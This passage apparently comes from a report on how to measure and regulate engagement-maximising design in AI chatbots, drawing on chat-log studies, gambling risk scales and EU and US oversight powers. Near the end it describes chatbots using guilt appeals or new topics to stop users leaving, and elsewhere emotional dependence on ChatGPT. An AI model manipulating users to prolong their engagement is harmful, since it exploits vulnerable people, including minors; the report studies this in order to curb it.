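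Donated chat logs come from volunteers, and the heaviest users may be too embarrassed to share what they wrote. The logs also omit the replies that the company's scoring model rejected, so researchers cannot tell from the logs which kinds of reply the training favoured.

Public posts are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026) describes an analysis of 137,154 posts from a ChatGPT forum. Signs of emotional dependence began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o launched. Emotional engagement appeared in at least 30.5% of complaints about GPT-5, compared with an OpenAI estimate of 1.9%. These percentages are hard to compare because the people who complain about a new model are likely to be those who were most attached to the old one.

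OpenAI's own estimate of attached users is much lower. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports that the company estimated 0.15% of users showed heightened emotional attachment in a given week. Even at that rate, a product with 100 million weekly users would have 150,000 attached users. OpenAI defined attachment, ran the classifier and published the result itself, so an independent team should repeat the count on a random sample.

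Researchers can use test accounts to see what an app shows to a particular kind of user. For *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024) posed as European teenagers on 17 platforms. They found 583 instances of 63 designs that prolong use by pressuring, enticing, trapping or lulling people. Social media platforms used twice as many of these designs as the other platforms.

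Counting designs helps identify things to investigate, but it gives a weak feature the same weight as a powerful one. The researchers also could not reproduce a real teenager's years of viewing, so a new account may not show what a highly personalised feed would.

### Rating scales for gambling products

Gambling regulators have already tried to turn lists of design features into a single risk score. ASTERIG, a tool first developed in Germany, rates a game from 0 to 10 on ten criteria and multiplies each rating by a weight. A game that lets people bet again within five seconds gets the maximum of 10 for speed, which has a weight of 8, so it adds 80 points to the total. The highest possible total is 620. Delfabbro and Parke (2021), in *Challenges in the Measurement of Gambling Product Risk*, scored a fast slot machine at 522.5, an online instant-win game at 395, a scratch card at 330 and a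 weekly lottery at 212.5.

The tool ranks slot machines well above lotteries, which matches the evidence on harm, but Delfabbro and Parke point out that most people could rank them this way without a tool. It is much worse at comparing similar products. A slot machine with three-second spins is 60 times faster than a scratch card that takes three minutes, but gets only 1.6 times as many points for speed. A game that takes half a second gets the same score as one that takes 4.9 seconds. Any game with both lights and sounds gets full marks for sensory design, and the size of the bet does not count.

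The British tool GAM-GaRD scores ten risk features and four protective ones. In *Gamgard Evaluation* (Frith, Beetham and colleagues, 2021), four people independently rated six New Zealand lottery products. Their agreement was perfect (1) for objective features such as speed and jackpot size, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance. It was −0.27 for "illusion of control", the false sense that a player can influence the result.

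Agreement between raters does not show that the scores predict harm. Frith and colleagues knew of no evidence that GAM-GaRD's risk categories match actual levels of harm, and its weights are secret. Gambling companies can also score their own games. New Zealand's national lottery does this, with a limit of 61. One of its games passed with a score of 52, but the lottery rejected it under a separate rule because the game's pictures of ice cream might appeal to children.

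| | ASTERIG | GAM-GaRD |
|---|---|---|
| Features scored | Ten | Ten risks and four protections |
| Share of maximum score for speed of play | 13% | 40% |
| Published weights | Yes | No |
| Evidence in its favour | Ranks slot machines above lotteries | Raters agree on most objective features |
| Main weakness | Separates similar games poorly | No proven link between categories and harm |

Parke helped to devise GAM-GaRD, so the critique of ASTERIG partly comes from a competitor. Readers can still check most of the critique's points because ASTERIG's weights are public.

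A scale of this kind for AI products would have the same problem distinguishing between similar ones. Nearly all chatbots reply within seconds and are available at home, so they would get full marks for speed and availability. To be valid, the scale would have to predict which of two chatbots has more compulsive users or lower endorsement. The scale's developers would need to test it on products they had not used to choose the weights, and use raters whom the AI companies do not pay.

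### Who can compel access

Gambling regulators can demand evidence before a product reaches customers. *Product risk*, from the international regulators' association IAGR, reports that the Dutch regulator requires a scientifically justified assessment for each type of game. Access to AI products and feeds depends on platform rules, consumer law and lawsuits.

The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from manipulating users or impairing their ability to make "free and informed decisions". For platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the European Commission can demand internal documents, carry out inspections and order access to data and algorithms. Approved researchers can also apply for data to study large-scale risks. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the act, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications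 and personalised recommendations. A company can contest such a finding before the Commission makes a final decision.

These powers do not apply to every AI product. A small companion app falls below the size threshold, and a private chatbot that does not publish users' content may not count as an online platform. The EU's AI Act also bans some manipulative techniques, but a regulator has to show that a technique causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

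The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions without first accusing them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders about companion chatbots to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The answers could cover much of what an inspector needs, but the agency does not have to publish them in full.

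American courts can force companies to hand over internal messages and experiment results to the people suing them. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case about addictive design, after a trial that made some internal documents public. But lawsuits are an unreliable way to get evidence, because judges can keep documents secret and a case can settle before anyone presents them in court.

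State laws on companion chatbots mostly regulate what the product does. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to remind minors to take breaks and to have a procedure for handling messages about suicide, but it does not give inspectors access to training records. AI Coachella Valley (2026) describes an Oregon bill from February that would ban guilt appeals and expressions of abandonment when a user tries to leave. An enforcer could check compliance by saying goodbye to the chatbot, without needing the company's records. A company could obey such a rule and still train its chatbot to prevent goodbyes, for example by raising a new topic whenever a conversation slows down.

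A regulator that orders documents also cannot obtain a measurement the company never made. If a company has never asked users whether they endorse the time they spend on its product, a regulator could require it to keep a random holdout group and have an independent team survey both that group and other users. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their designs every year, which gives the Commission an opportunity to ask for this.
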